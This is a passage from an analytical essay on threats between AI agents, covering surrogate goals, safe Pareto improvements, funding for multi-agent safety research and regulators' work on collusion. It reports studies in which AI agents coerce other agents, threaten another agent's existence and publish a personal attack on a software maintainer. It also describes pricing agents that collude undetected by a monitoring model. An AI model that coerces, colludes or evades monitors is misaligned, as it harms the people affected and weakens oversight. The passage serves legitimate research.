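3. It lets other agents check that this is so.
4. A threatener can now win the same concessions with the button. If pressing it is cheaper than doing real harm, the threatener will prefer to threaten that.
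5. If the agent refuses, the threatener presses the button and nobody gets hurt.

Suppose that when a threat is carried out, the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 5, and that this happens 10% of the time. The expected loss is then 10 for the target and 0.5 for the threatener. If the threatener instead threatens to press a button that harms neither side, and the target concedes as often as before, both expected losses fall to about zero.

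The target still loses something whenever it gives in. If the threatener demands 20 and gets it in the other 90% of cases, the target loses 18 on average through concessions, and the surrogate goal does not reduce this loss. The table compares this with a policy of never giving in.

| Target's policy | Target's average loss | Threatener's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28 | 17.5 |
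| Surrogate goal with a free button | 18 | 18 |
| Never gives in, and the threatener doesn't try | 0 | 0 |
| Never gives in, but the threatener acts anyway | 100 | −5 |

On these numbers, never giving in beats the surrogate goal if fewer than 18% of threateners would go ahead regardless. A shop dealing with petty criminals might reasonably expect that, but two armed AI systems with fixed policies might not. If the loss from a carried-out threat is far greater than 100, even a small chance of one favours the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off, so the threatener has no reason to resist the change. The target also doesn't have to work out how strong its bargaining position is, as it would when trying to buy the threatener off.

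Because anyone can press the button without losing anything, a stranger who could never have hurt Bob might demand money too. Bob's agent therefore has to work out what real threat the other party could have made, and respond to that. Even a genuine threatener now loses 0.5 less on average, which could make a few very small demands worthwhile that weren't before. The designer can reduce this effect by choosing a harmless event that is almost as bad for the threatener as the real one, say a loss of 4.9 instead of nothing.

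### Building one into a language model

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing other people from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with a real threat and a harmless one that would cost the same to carry out. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The real threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the harmless one is to burn the money that spreading them would have cost. The team asked the model 20 times per scenario whether it would give in or refuse, then compared how often it gave in to the harmless threat with how often it had originally given in to the real one.

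A prompt that explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one did badly. The model may reason that burnt money can't hurt its user and so refuse more often, which defeats the purpose. Splitting the task into separate conversations worked better. One checks whether the message contains a threat to burn money, another rewrites it as the real threat the other party would otherwise have made, and a final one answers the rewritten message with no mention of surrogate goals. This came close to the original behaviour. Training GPT-3.5 to respond to the harmless versions with its own answers to the real threats came slightly closer.

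The trained model had more side effects than the method with separate conversations. In another set of 1,216 situations, money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, such as a bush fire. Training changed the model's choices in these situations by about nine percentage points, while the method with separate conversations changed them by between one and five. Such side effects matter because an agent could waste effort preventing money from burning when no one has made a threat.

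The experiment shows that a model can treat two threats alike, which is the second of the five steps. No opponent decided which threat to make, so the results don't show whether a threatener would switch to the harmless one. Real disputes are also more complicated. For example, Bob might answer negative adverts with positive ones, and it isn't obvious what the matching response to burnt money would be. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old, and newer ones would probably follow the simple prompt better.

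### How models respond to threats without one

In early trials for the same study, some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The team had to add instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour before it could test surrogate goals.

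Smith and colleagues tested a situation closer to a live dispute, with much more recent models. Two AI assistants arranged a meeting for their users, and one was told to coerce the other and given tools to penalize it. The coercing assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when it negotiated fairly. Another 44.7% of runs ended with no meeting, a bad result for both users. This happened mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, though those talks had fewer turns than the others, which may have inflated the figure. Claude often offered a compromise, but the other assistant held out for more. When agents instead acted as reviewers and rejected a request after a threat, they usually named the coercion and judged the case on its merits.

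Threats were less effective in the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence*, where 29% of Claude's threats and 27% of GPT-5.2's led the opponent to de-escalate.

Models also differ greatly in how readily they threaten others. In the office simulation with Atlas, the four models from companies other than Anthropic threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, according to *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, while Anthropic's two models did nothing stronger than describe the task differently. In a comment on the benchmark, Ozerov supported its creators' idea of giving the models a tool that really wipes Atlas, partly to find out how often they would use it. An agent has already tried coercion outside a laboratory. Anthropic (2026) describes how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a popular charting library,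 to make him change his mind after he rejected its code.

These results suggest that threats between agents will be common enough to matter. They provide little evidence about which responses work best, because none of the experiments tested how threateners adapt to a policy that the target's designer chose in advance.

### Improvements that hold whatever the original plan

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagined players who each send a representative to play a game for them, and asked whether the players could change their representatives' instructions so that every player was certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions. Such a change is called "safe" because the players can be certain of this without estimating how their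 representatives would have played.

The Center on Long-Term Risk now uses a broader definition. Let p be the strategies that all the agents would originally have followed, and let f be the change. Then f is an SPI if

payoff to each agent under f(p) ≥ payoff to that agent under p

for every p in the range considered. The surrogate goal in the example passes, because the target's average loss falls from 28 to 18 and the threatener's gain rises from 17.5 to 18. A rule that every dispute must end in an even split fails, because an agent that would have won 70 out of 100 gets only 50.

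Simulated conflict is another example. The two sides bargain as they would have done, but if the talks fail, they simulate the war and honour the result. The two evenly matched states in the previous section each expected 40 from a war over a territory worth 100. A simulated war leaves the territory intact, so each state expects 50. If one state had an 80% chance of winning, the two would get 80 and 20 on average, instead of 64 and 16 from a real war.

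The weaker state can accept the 80–20 split without thinking it fair, as long as it accepts that a real war would have given it less. The same goes for surrogate goals, where each side still makes the demands it would have made anyway. This avoids a dispute in which one agent insists on Nash's bargaining rule and the other on Kalai and Smorodinsky's, which is probably the best reason to take safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) seriously.

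Simulated wars have practical difficulties, however. The two states must agree on a simulator, and a state with a secret weapon would have to reveal it or leave it out of the simulation. The loser must then hand over land that its army could still defend. Some societies have managed something similar with single combat between champions. The Center cites this as a precedent but acknowledges important differences.

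An SPI can also leave a terrible outcome only slightly less terrible. In one of the Center's examples, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80% and backs its demand with a doomsday device. Under the SPI they make the same demands, but if the talks fail, they fight for control of the world without using the device, which is better for everyone than setting it off.

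### When would each side agree to one?

A change that would benefit everyone can still fail if each agent thinks it would do better by staying out. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, using programs that can read one another's code. In their example, two assistants, each acting for a different user, choose among three meeting slots. The first user values slot 1 at 3 and the others at 1, while the second values slot 2 at 3 and the others at 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing.

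Each assistant may insist on its user's favourite because it expects the other to yield. The remedy is a clause that commits both programs to slot 3 if they clash, and that takes effect only if the other program has a matching clause. Each user then gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is at least as well off, by its own estimate, with such a clause as without one. Agents that reason this way can expect at least the lowest payoff they could get from any efficient deal (one that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off). In the example, that payoff is 1.

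No stronger guarantee is possible in general, and this one can be modest. When two agents divide 100, the worst efficient deal for each agent gives everything to the other, so each is guaranteed only zero. This guarantee would matter a great deal if the alternative were a war in which both sides lost more than the prize was worth, but it doesn't protect either agent from a bad bargain.

The Center's agenda identifies three ways the incentive to join could fail. Agents that join might bargain harder. Once only a button is at stake, Bob's agent has less reason to give in, and if it starts refusing more often, Alice will go back to the adverts. Alice might also raise her demands, since she no longer loses anything when a threat fails.

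The proposed solution is participation independence, which means an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart joins the SPI. If it demands 60 from a counterpart that stays out, it must also demand 60 from one that joins. The counterpart then can't weaken its position by joining.

An SPI can make an agent greedier even if the agent satisfies participation independence. The agent might have settled on demanding 60 instead of 50 from everyone because it expected most of them to join. The Center is considering a stricter condition that would rule this out, but hasn't decided whether agents need it. If they do, designers will have to install a surrogate goal before they settle the agent's demands, because an agent that already cares about the button has something to lose and will bargain accordingly, whereas a designer who knows that only a button is at risk could set reckless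 demands.

Agents that stay out might also bargain harder if they see willingness to join as a sign of weakness. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that this won't happen. They argue that an agent can offer the safer outcome only to counterparts that haven't raised their demands, so raising them would be self-defeating. This works if agents examine each other closely, but it is less convincing if a counterpart notices only that an agent uses SPIs and asks for more because of it. The Center also says that one of the published algorithms needs repair because it offers the safer outcome unconditionally and so can be exploited. Another 2026 post, summarised in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, considers the opposite signal, in which an agent stays out to show how aggressive it is.

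Finally, agents could agree that they want a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) but disagree about which one. For example, two states might each insist on using their own simulator. As a partial solution, each agent could list several outcomes it would accept after a clash, leaving out any that would give the other side more than it would have got if the agent had surrendered completely. The other side then gains nothing by provoking a clash, and the lists are likely to overlap.

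All of this requires considerable transparency. In the model that DiGiovanni and colleagues use, an agent can verify both what its counterpart does and what it would have done in other circumstances. Nobody can check a large neural network that thoroughly. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, look for SPIs that rely on promises whose breach would be visible afterwards, such as a promise not to use a certain weapon. That seems more practical for existing systems, although detecting a breach afterwards is of little use if the breach was catastrophic.

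### Designs that developers might rule out by accident

The Center published its SPI agenda in April 2026, after a workshop with outside experts. The Center expects capable AI systems to use SPIs by default, but worries that earlier systems or their developers will unintentionally make this impossible. Its main example is a sensible-looking rule that an AI system must never change its own values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give that approval, a surviving system could not adopt a surrogate goal to limit the next conflict.

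The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when no human is available, and thinks it would add minimal risk. That seems optimistic, because a system with bad values might persuade itself that the exception applied. Developers would also be giving up a simple rule to gain protection in a very unusual situation. A better argument for acting early is that designers may have to install surrogate goals before an agent makes other commitments, and a race to commit would leave little time to do so.

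Besides testing whether models endorse rash commitments, the Center plans to test whether they understand SPIs. It will check whether a model suggests an SPI when the situation clearly calls for one, whether it can tell a real SPI from a false one, and whether it is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The Center's staff have the informal impression that current models are mostly poor at this kind of reasoning. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes a way to run the tests.

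By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had published a brief report on its first tests and begun to build a benchmark. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, "very limited capacity" held back progress, so it ran a four-week online course in August to find people it might hire. One of its eight summer fellows worked on safe Pareto improvements.

### Reasons for doubt

If SPIs are useful, capable AI systems may discover them unaided, and researchers could leave the details to those systems. The Center accepts much of this and argues only that the stakes justify making an already likely outcome more likely. This is reasonable if a few years of work could keep the option of using SPIs open, but the argument depends on showing that somebody is about to close off that option, and so far the evidence for that consists of invented scenarios.

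One researcher who commented on the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda had prioritized other work after failing to find good enough ways to make progress on SPIs. He asked for a list of concrete situations in which SPIs would help. The request is fair, because the published examples are either very small, such as choosing a meeting slot, or involve doomsday devices. A developer deciding what to train next month needs examples between these extremes.

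Interventions could also backfire. An agent trained to give in to harmless threats would hand over money when nothing was at stake, and criminals would look for ways to exploit that. If the surrogate goal were badly designed, the agent might harm its principal's interests to protect it. Even a perfectly designed goal could increase the number of threats, because extortionists would lose nothing when their threats failed. Participation independence is meant to prevent this, but nobody has shown that a trained model can satisfy it.

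For ordinary extortion, the weight w on outside work is fairly high, because a firm that expects criminals to threaten its purchasing agent can get most of what it needs from backups, spending limits, human approval and the police. For surrogate goals and SPIs, w is probably close to 0.01, since criminal lawyers and hostage negotiators have never been able to redesign what a victim cares about. Solvability is much harder to judge, and further theorems about ideal programs won't settle it. It would be more informative to repeat the money-burning experiment with current models and a live opponent that can choose between real and harmless threats. Researchers could then measure how often the opponent switches to harmless threats, and check whether it demands more and whether the target starts to refuse once it knows that nothing is at stake.

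## Who pays for research on AI interaction, and what do the funders exclude?

Several funders now support research on how AI agents interact. Any of them could afford to test surrogate goals against a live opponent, which would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but the rules of the newest programme would make such a test awkward to fund. Regulators have far larger budgets, though they spend most of that money on work unrelated to AI.

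### Where the money comes from

In June 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA invited proposals for research on the safety of large groups of interacting agents. Schmidt Sciences is the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is also contributing. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total funding at up to $10 million. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for a larger project, and both kinds of project could last one or two years.

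The funders planned to announce their decisions in the autumn. The Cooperative AI Foundation's blog listed no awards as of 26 October, so it was still unclear how much of the money would go to each problem.

The foundation also makes its own grants, including $500,000 to a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University that studies the game theory of cooperation between AI systems. More recent grants, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation, include roughly $65,000 for a project at Uppsala University on measuring how well AI systems can coerce others, and less than $40,000 for a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of how interacting AI agents could affect international security. In 2024 the foundation spent £1.73 million, including about £750,000 in grants to institutions (Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*).

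ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is much larger, but its first grants are mostly for security tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven tooling projects, including one that hides watermarks in the movements of robots. Two more teams do theoretical work in cryptography and complexity theory. One of them is developing models that produce a checkable proof with each answer.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. In the first round it awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, most of them probably not about interaction. The Canadian partner, CIFAR (2026), is giving four projects $165,000 each for a year and lists game theory among the fields the projects draw on. In February 2026 the British government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*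 that a second round was due to open, but in *The Alignment Project* the institute now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026.

The Center on Long-Term Risk does its own research, including on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs). Its *2025 Budget* (2025) set planned spending at about £1.5 million, down from the £2.36 million it spent in 2024 (Charity Commission's *Financial history CENTER ON LONG-TERM RISK*).

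| Source of money | Amount | Period | Share for AI interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint call | Up to $10m | Total, for projects of 1–2 years | All |
| Cooperative AI Foundation | £1.73m | Yearly (2024), including running costs | Nearly all |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | Nearly £50m | Total | Most, but mainly security |
| Alignment Project | Over £27m | Total, first round | Unknown, probably small |
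| Center on Long-Term Risk | £1.5m | Yearly (2025 plan) | Unknown |

Adding up the rows could count some money twice. ARIA and Schmidt Sciences support both the joint call and the Alignment Project. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google Funding Conditions* explains that any of several partners may pay for a given award under the joint call, so some of the $10 million could come from budgets already in the table. The foundation has also given the Center £74,344 to study how models acquire goals such as spite.

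Funding for work on threats is more concentrated than the table suggests. Macroscopic Ventures, a philanthropic funder, committed $11.4 million over four years to the Cooperative AI Foundation and also supports the Center on Long-Term Risk, according to the Center's *Transparency*. If Macroscopic stopped funding both, much of this small field would shrink at once.

### What the joint call will pay for

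Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists four priority areas. The first is realistic test environments in which many agents with tools and memory interact over long periods. The second is the science of agent networks, including how failures spread between agents and whether a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has.

The third area is the infrastructure that agents use to identify themselves, build reputations and make commitments. The funders want ways for agents to bind themselves without an outside enforcer, especially through commitments that take effect only if the other side makes a matching one. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' example, the clause that sends two clashing assistants to the third meeting slot is one such commitment. The funders also want defences against threats, but they mention threats only briefly, as one risk of letting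 agents delegate to other agents.

The fourth area, oversight and control, includes detecting collusion, tracing a failure to the agents that caused it, and stabilising volatile networks with circuit breakers or limits on how fast agents may act. Collusion and cascades are therefore well covered, and commitments have their own section. Military escalation is not among the suggested topics, although a test environment built for companies' agents might later help to study it.

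Reviewers also assess what the funders call philanthropic fit. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" should make commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. Research on preventing collusion would easily meet this criterion, but research on stopping one company's delivery robots from blocking each other probably would not.

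This test is sensible, but it covers only whether companies will do the work, and neglectedness also depends on whether a central bank or an economics department already does it. An applicant could pass by proposing a simulated market in which trading agents herd, even though the Bank of England and its partners are building something very similar in Project Logos. Reviewers may well notice the overlap, but the criterion doesn't require them to look for it.

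### What it leaves out

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* lists ten exclusions. Some narrow the focus, such as those covering the safety of individual agents or AI that helps people negotiate with each other. Three bear directly on commitments and threats.

The funders exclude purely conceptual, philosophical or policy-oriented work that has neither a technical element nor a plausible route to a real system. They would reject a legal essay on what should count as a threat. A proof about SPIs might qualify because it is technical, but the next exclusion could rule it out.

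That exclusion covers "toy systems", meaning studies that don't involve advanced AI agents in realistic conditions. The funders mention simple auctions and repeated games with simple payoffs. They will consider such a study only if the applicant has a credible method for extending its results to populations of agents that use language and tools and have persistent memory. The game in which two agents each demand 60% of a resource would not qualify by itself, and neither would the Q-learning experiments that first showed pricing programs colluding.

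The remaining exclusion probably limits research on threats the most. The funders will not pay for training methods, model specifications or constitutions (written principles that developers train a model to follow) that make individual agents more cooperative if these are evaluated only at the "individual or pairwise level". A threat usually involves two parties, so the obvious experiment is to train one agent and test it against one opponent. Rules about which commitments an agent may make would also normally belong in a model specification.

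A determined applicant could design around these rules. Suppose a simulated marketplace contains 50 purchasing agents, half of them with a surrogate goal, and five agents that try to extort money. Researchers could measure how many threats the extortionists make, how many are real, and whether they avoid the protected agents and target the others. Unlike a pairwise test, this would show whether threats multiply once extortionists lose nothing when a threat fails. But the pairwise test has to come first, because it makes little sense to build the marketplace before anyone knows whether a trained agent can keep a surrogate goal under pressure from a single opponent. Under these rules, that test would need to be the first stage of a larger project.

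Excluding toy systems is a smaller loss, because the evidence most lacking is from agents that companies might use. A funder with $10 million can reasonably insist on that evidence.

The funders say they left out some topics because others are pursuing them, which was true of theory until recently. The UK AI Security Institute's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* invited work on games between programs that can read each other's code, including which kinds of equilibrium make sense when AI systems can credibly commit. It was interested because some plans for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to monitor another, and those plans fail if the two collude. A theorist studying threats between rival companies' agents would therefore have found it hard to fit their work to that purpose, and the Alignment Project has now closed to applications.

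AI companies are the obvious alternative funders for work on training agents. The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun drafting policies to propose to them and planned to turn these into practical requests in 2026, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). A company could do the pairwise work without a grant, but it would need a reason to, and few customers are likely to ask for a surrogate goal.

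### The public bodies

This table gives a sense of scale using the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which advises diplomats in Geneva. Their accounts don't list work on AI interaction separately, so the shares are guesses. Dollar figures here and below assume $1.30 to the pound.

| Body | Yearly budget, roughly | Guess at share on AI interaction | Amount |
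|---|---|---|---|
| CMA | $150m | 2% | $3m |
| SEC | $2.1bn | 0.5% | $10m |
| UN Institute for Disarmament Research | $10m | 20% | $2m |

These shares correspond to about 20 full-time staff each at the CMA and the SEC. That seems plausible for the CMA, which has a data science team but spends most of its money on mergers, consumer protection and ordinary competition cases. The SEC mostly deals with fraud, company disclosures and the supervision of financial firms. The disarmament institute is much smaller, but AI is one of its main subjects.

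Other organisations also work in each field. Competition authorities in Washington, Brussels and elsewhere might bring the yearly total for collusion to five times the CMA's figure, and academic economists might add $5 million, making about $20 million. Other market regulators and central banks might raise the total for cascades to $40 million. Foreign ministries, the Red Cross, campaigners and research institutes could easily spend $20 million on military AI, ten times as much as the UN institute. Any of these totals could be wrong by a factor of three.

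### How crowded is each problem?

The value of the next dollar spent on a problem is proportional to 1/(R + wS), where R is the problem's yearly alignment funding, S is outside fields' yearly spending on AI, and w is the share of S that is relevant. S includes only spending on AI because a regulator's whole budget also covers unrelated work. Using the SEC's whole budget, with w at 0.5, would count accounting fraud investigations as research on trading agents. It would make the next dollar spent on cascades seem worth about a thousandth of what it would be worth if alignment funding were the only funding.

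This estimate of R assumes that the joint call awards its full $10 million over two years, or $5 million a year. The Cooperative AI Foundation adds about $2.3 million. The Center adds about $0.6 million if a third of its budget goes to SPIs, and the Alignment Project adds $0.9 million if a twentieth of its grants concern interaction and last two years. The total is about $9 million a year, excluding what AI companies spend on their own staff. Perhaps half pays for test environments and other general work. The rest might be split into $2 million for collusion, $1 million for cascades, $0.5 million for escalation and $1 million for threats.

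Outside alignment research, the spending closest to work on threats is ARIA's Scaling Trust programme, which aims at secure coordination. It comes to about $16 million a year if ARIA spreads the money over four years.

The ranges for w depend on what the next grant would buy:

- For collusion, w is about 0.5 if the grant would pay for another measurement of how pricing agents behave, since economists do this already. It is closer to 0.1 for training agents not to collude.
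- For cascades, 0.5 suits sudden crashes on exchanges and may even be too low. A value of 0.05 suits agents that trade privately, which regulators have barely begun to study.
- For escalation, 0.01 applies to fast exchanges between opposed systems. Work on human control of nuclear weapons might justify 0.1.
- For threats, 0.01 applies to surrogate goals and SPIs. Better tools for checking commitments would help with these too, so 0.1 is possible.

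| Harm | R ($m a year) | S ($m a year) | w | R + wS | Value of the next dollar, compared with w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collusion | 2 | 20 | 0.1–0.5 | 4–12 | 50%–17% |
| Cascades | 1 | 40 | 0.05–0.5 | 3–21 | 33%–5% |
| Escalation | 0.5 | 20 | 0.01–0.1 | 0.7–2.5 | 71%–20% |
| Threats | 1 | 16 | 0.01–0.1 | 1.2–2.6 | 86%–38% |

If the two problems were equally large and equally solvable, the next dollar would do between 1.5 and 10 times as much good on threats as on collusion. They almost certainly aren't, so these figures compare how crowded the problems are and don't rank them. Even the difference in crowding would nearly disappear if outside spending on collusion were a third of the guess, and w were at the low end of its range for collusion and the high end for threats.

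For collusion and cascades, the result depends mainly on w and S. If w is 0.3, doubling R for collusion would lower the value of the next dollar by a fifth, while doubling S would lower it by more than two-fifths. A funder interested in these problems should therefore spend its time finding out what economists and regulators are doing.

For threats, by contrast, the joint call's awards will affect the case for further funding more than anything a regulator is likely to do, at least if w is near 0.01. Doubling S would lower the value of the next dollar by only about 12%. If the call made two $1 million awards for two-year projects on threats, R would double and the value would fall by 46%.

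Public accounts don't show how much armed forces spend on classified research into escalation. If they spent $50 million a year on classified work and a fifth of it dealt with how opposed systems react to each other, R + wS would rise from 0.7 to 10.7, and escalation would look about as crowded as collusion. But outsiders would not benefit much from results they couldn't read, and each side might keep its findings from the other.

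The value of an extra dollar also depends on the shape of the curve. Under the 1/R rule, a dollar spent on threats, using the least crowded estimate, is worth about 18 times as much as a dollar spent on cascades, using the most crowded estimate. On the gentler curve from the GiveWell model, it is worth about three times as much.

### Is money what is missing?

The formula depends on funders being able to turn money into research, and recent evidence that they can is mixed. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation received about 350 grant applications and funded three, worth £657,000. It ended the year with £2.7 million in cash, although its policy required a reserve of only about £150,000 (*Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024)). It seems to have been shorter of suitable proposals than of money. The foundation responded by describing its priorities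 more precisely and adding grants for early-career researchers.

The Alignment Project received over 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in its first batch, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Its remit was much broader than agent interaction, so these numbers may only show that more people are ready to work on alignment in general than on that topic.

The Center on Long-Term Risk is short of staff. Its executive director stepped down in January 2025, and its new research director left in August. It sought $400,000 to expand in 2026, but most of the planned research posts were for work on the personas that language models adopt, not on SPIs.

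Training more researchers would help, but students get little funding. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose 14 PhD fellows from 240 applicants for 2026 (*Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*), and at least one of its fellows works on SPIs. In the first round, half of the 16 fellows received a full funding package. The 2027 round offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing but doesn't cover tuition or living costs (*Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*). A student whose university won't pay for a thesis on threats between AI agents will probably choose another subject. A funder who wants more of this work may achieve more with a few full stipends than with another call for proposals.

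## Does regulators' work replace alignment-funded research or depend on it?

The crowding estimates assume that regulators' relevant work replaces alignment-funded research, so they undervalue that research wherever a regulator needs a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Work that would happen anyway

Regulators can do things that no charity can. The CMA can investigate firms openly or covertly, and it uses AI to search for breaches of competition and consumer law. By March 2026 it had used new consumer-protection powers to open cases against eight businesses and had sent advisory letters to 100 others. When Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI, Breeden (2026) replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* with a long list of work in progress, including a regular survey of how financial firms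 use AI and a project with industry on how AI might speed up contagion in markets.

Regulators also move quickly once harm is visible, as the SEC did after the 2010 flash crash. Firms have their own reasons to prevent accidents, as Knight Capital's losses showed. People who take part in a British cartel risk disqualification as directors or a criminal conviction. A foundation that pays for a safety test for trading agents may therefore only be funding work that a bank or regulator would have paid for anyway.

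The argument is weaker for collusion, because a firm profits when its agent colludes to keep prices high. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper by researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal, IBM and elsewhere, argues that competition between AI vendors won't prevent this. Firms want agents that raise profits, so vendors would compete to supply the ones that reach high prices fastest.

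Expected future spending also affects how neglected a problem is. Suppose a problem receives $1 million this year and nobody needs the answer for five years. If spending stays flat, the five-year total will be $5 million, but if it doubles every year, the total will be $31 million. If R in the 1/R rule is the five-year total, an extra dollar is worth about a sixth as much in the doubling case as in the flat one. This applies to work that someone could do equally well later. A grant that improves how others spend the later money, for instance by producing a test that every regulator then uses, can be worth more because that money is coming.

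Official attention is growing. In June 2026 Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). In August the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026). On 30 October four British regulators issued a joint statement on personal AI agents, which appears alongside the CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has asked for more work on agents in payments and markets. The Bank sees no systemic risk from them yet but expects the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly.

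In five years, regulators will probably be giving trading agents and shopping agents plenty of attention. There is less reason to expect this for surrogate goals or for rules about which commitments an agent may make. Regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, and a war between AI systems with conflicting commitments might leave no one able to learn from it.

### Safeguards that nobody has built yet

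A regulator can order a safeguard only if someone knows how to build it. Exchanges could pause trading in 2010 because prices are easy to measure and each exchange controls its own market. Interactions between AI agents are often hard to measure, and no single operator controls where they happen. In 2024 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* argued that governing these interactions would require new infrastructure, such as agent IDs and tools for tracking behaviour, which regulators could not create alone.

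A regulator can multiply the value of research. Suppose a grant raises the chance of a working safeguard by five percentage points, and the safeguard would prevent $1 billion of harm if every firm used it. If one firm in ten adopts it voluntarily, the grant is worth $5 million. If a regulator gets eight in ten to adopt it, the grant is worth $40 million. This assumes that the regulator wouldn't have paid for the research itself, which is the main point the two sides disagree about.

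Two British authorities have already asked for safeguards of this kind. The CMA advises firms that price with language models to consider "explicit anti-collusion constraints". The obvious constraint is an instruction in the prompt, but the evidence that this works is mixed. It worked on the GPT-5-mini agents that Keppo and colleagues tested, but the DeepSeek-R1 agents in the Mila and IBM experiments kept colluding after being told not to.

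*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, by Abdullah Garra, compares a warning in the prompt with two other remedies for collusion. Garra repeated Fish and colleagues' two-seller experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1, for about $100 in total. Without any remedy, the prompt wording that stressed profitability led to prices above the competitive level in 76% of runs. The warning lowered prices but did not eliminate the problem. Deducting expected legal damages from the agents' profits brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding a third seller that priced at random had the largest effect, pushing prices below the competitive benchmark for that market.

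The damages remedy comes from a model that Joseph Harrington published in 2005. A fixed fine is the same whether a cartel overcharges by a little or a lot, so it gives an existing cartel no reason to moderate its price. Damages, however, grow with the overcharge. If authorities catch one cartel in ten and courts award three times the overcharge, each extra dollar of overcharge costs the cartel 30 cents on average.

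Garra's two more effective remedies are of little use to the firms the CMA was advising, because a firm can't impose damages on its whole market or supply its own new competitor. An authority would struggle with them too, because nobody can observe the competitive price in a real market, whereas a researcher running a simulation knows it and can calculate the overcharge exactly.

The Mila and IBM team came closer to what the CMA asked for. They found preliminary evidence that they could steer agents towards competitive pricing and that the effect carried over to new situations. They could also steer agents towards extreme collusion, and a second language model that read the agents' reasoning could not detect the difference. They therefore want firms, before letting an agent set prices, to prove through behavioural tests that it competes. Such tests would give the authorities something definite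 to require, but nobody has yet developed a comprehensive one.

The Bank of England's request is more ambitious. Breeden's letter says that work on simulated markets could explore how agents' objectives should take account of public policy aims, an idea she repeated in her June speech. In its simplest form, an agent would maximise

profit − k × disruption to the market

where k is how much weight the regulator wants it to give to an orderly market. Choosing k is hard enough, but measuring disruption is harder. In the flash crash, the fund's program could not have calculated the damage it was about to do without predicting how the fast traders would respond. And if the agent is a language model, someone also has to make sure that it keeps to this objective when a large profit is available for ignoring it.

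Project Logos, the central banks' simulated market, should help with measurement. The BIS says the project will explore "interventions in shaping behavior", but the planned results are a simulation, a way of running experiments, some observations and a list of further research. The Bank is already looking to alignment researchers for help beyond measurement. It works with the UK AI Security Institute on the risks from advanced agents, and Breeden cited the institute's research on misalignment in her speech.

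So neither authority can yet get what it asked for, and both need research that they are poorly placed to do. They don't necessarily need philanthropists for it, since the AI Security Institute is a public body and IBM employs some of the people who steered the pricing agents. There is a good case for using outside money to train agents and test whether the training lasts. The case for building another simulated market is much weaker, because central banks have started building their own.

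### Carrying methods between fields

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a September 2026 memo from the Cooperative AI Foundation, is an attempt to bring the two kinds of work together. It grew out of a Paris workshop that the foundation ran with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, for 40 experts in governance, law, ethics and technical research. The memo discusses lessons from financial markets, self-driving vehicles and legal systems, and proposes five kinds of action. The table pairs each with something similar that already exists.

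| Action | What the memo proposes | Similar existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Standard agent IDs and registries of models | Identifier codes for firms in financial markets |
| Evaluate | Tests of how agents behave with other systems, including conflict and collusion | Tests that firms run on their own trading programs |
| Monitor | Constant monitoring and automatic containment at machine speed | Circuit breakers |
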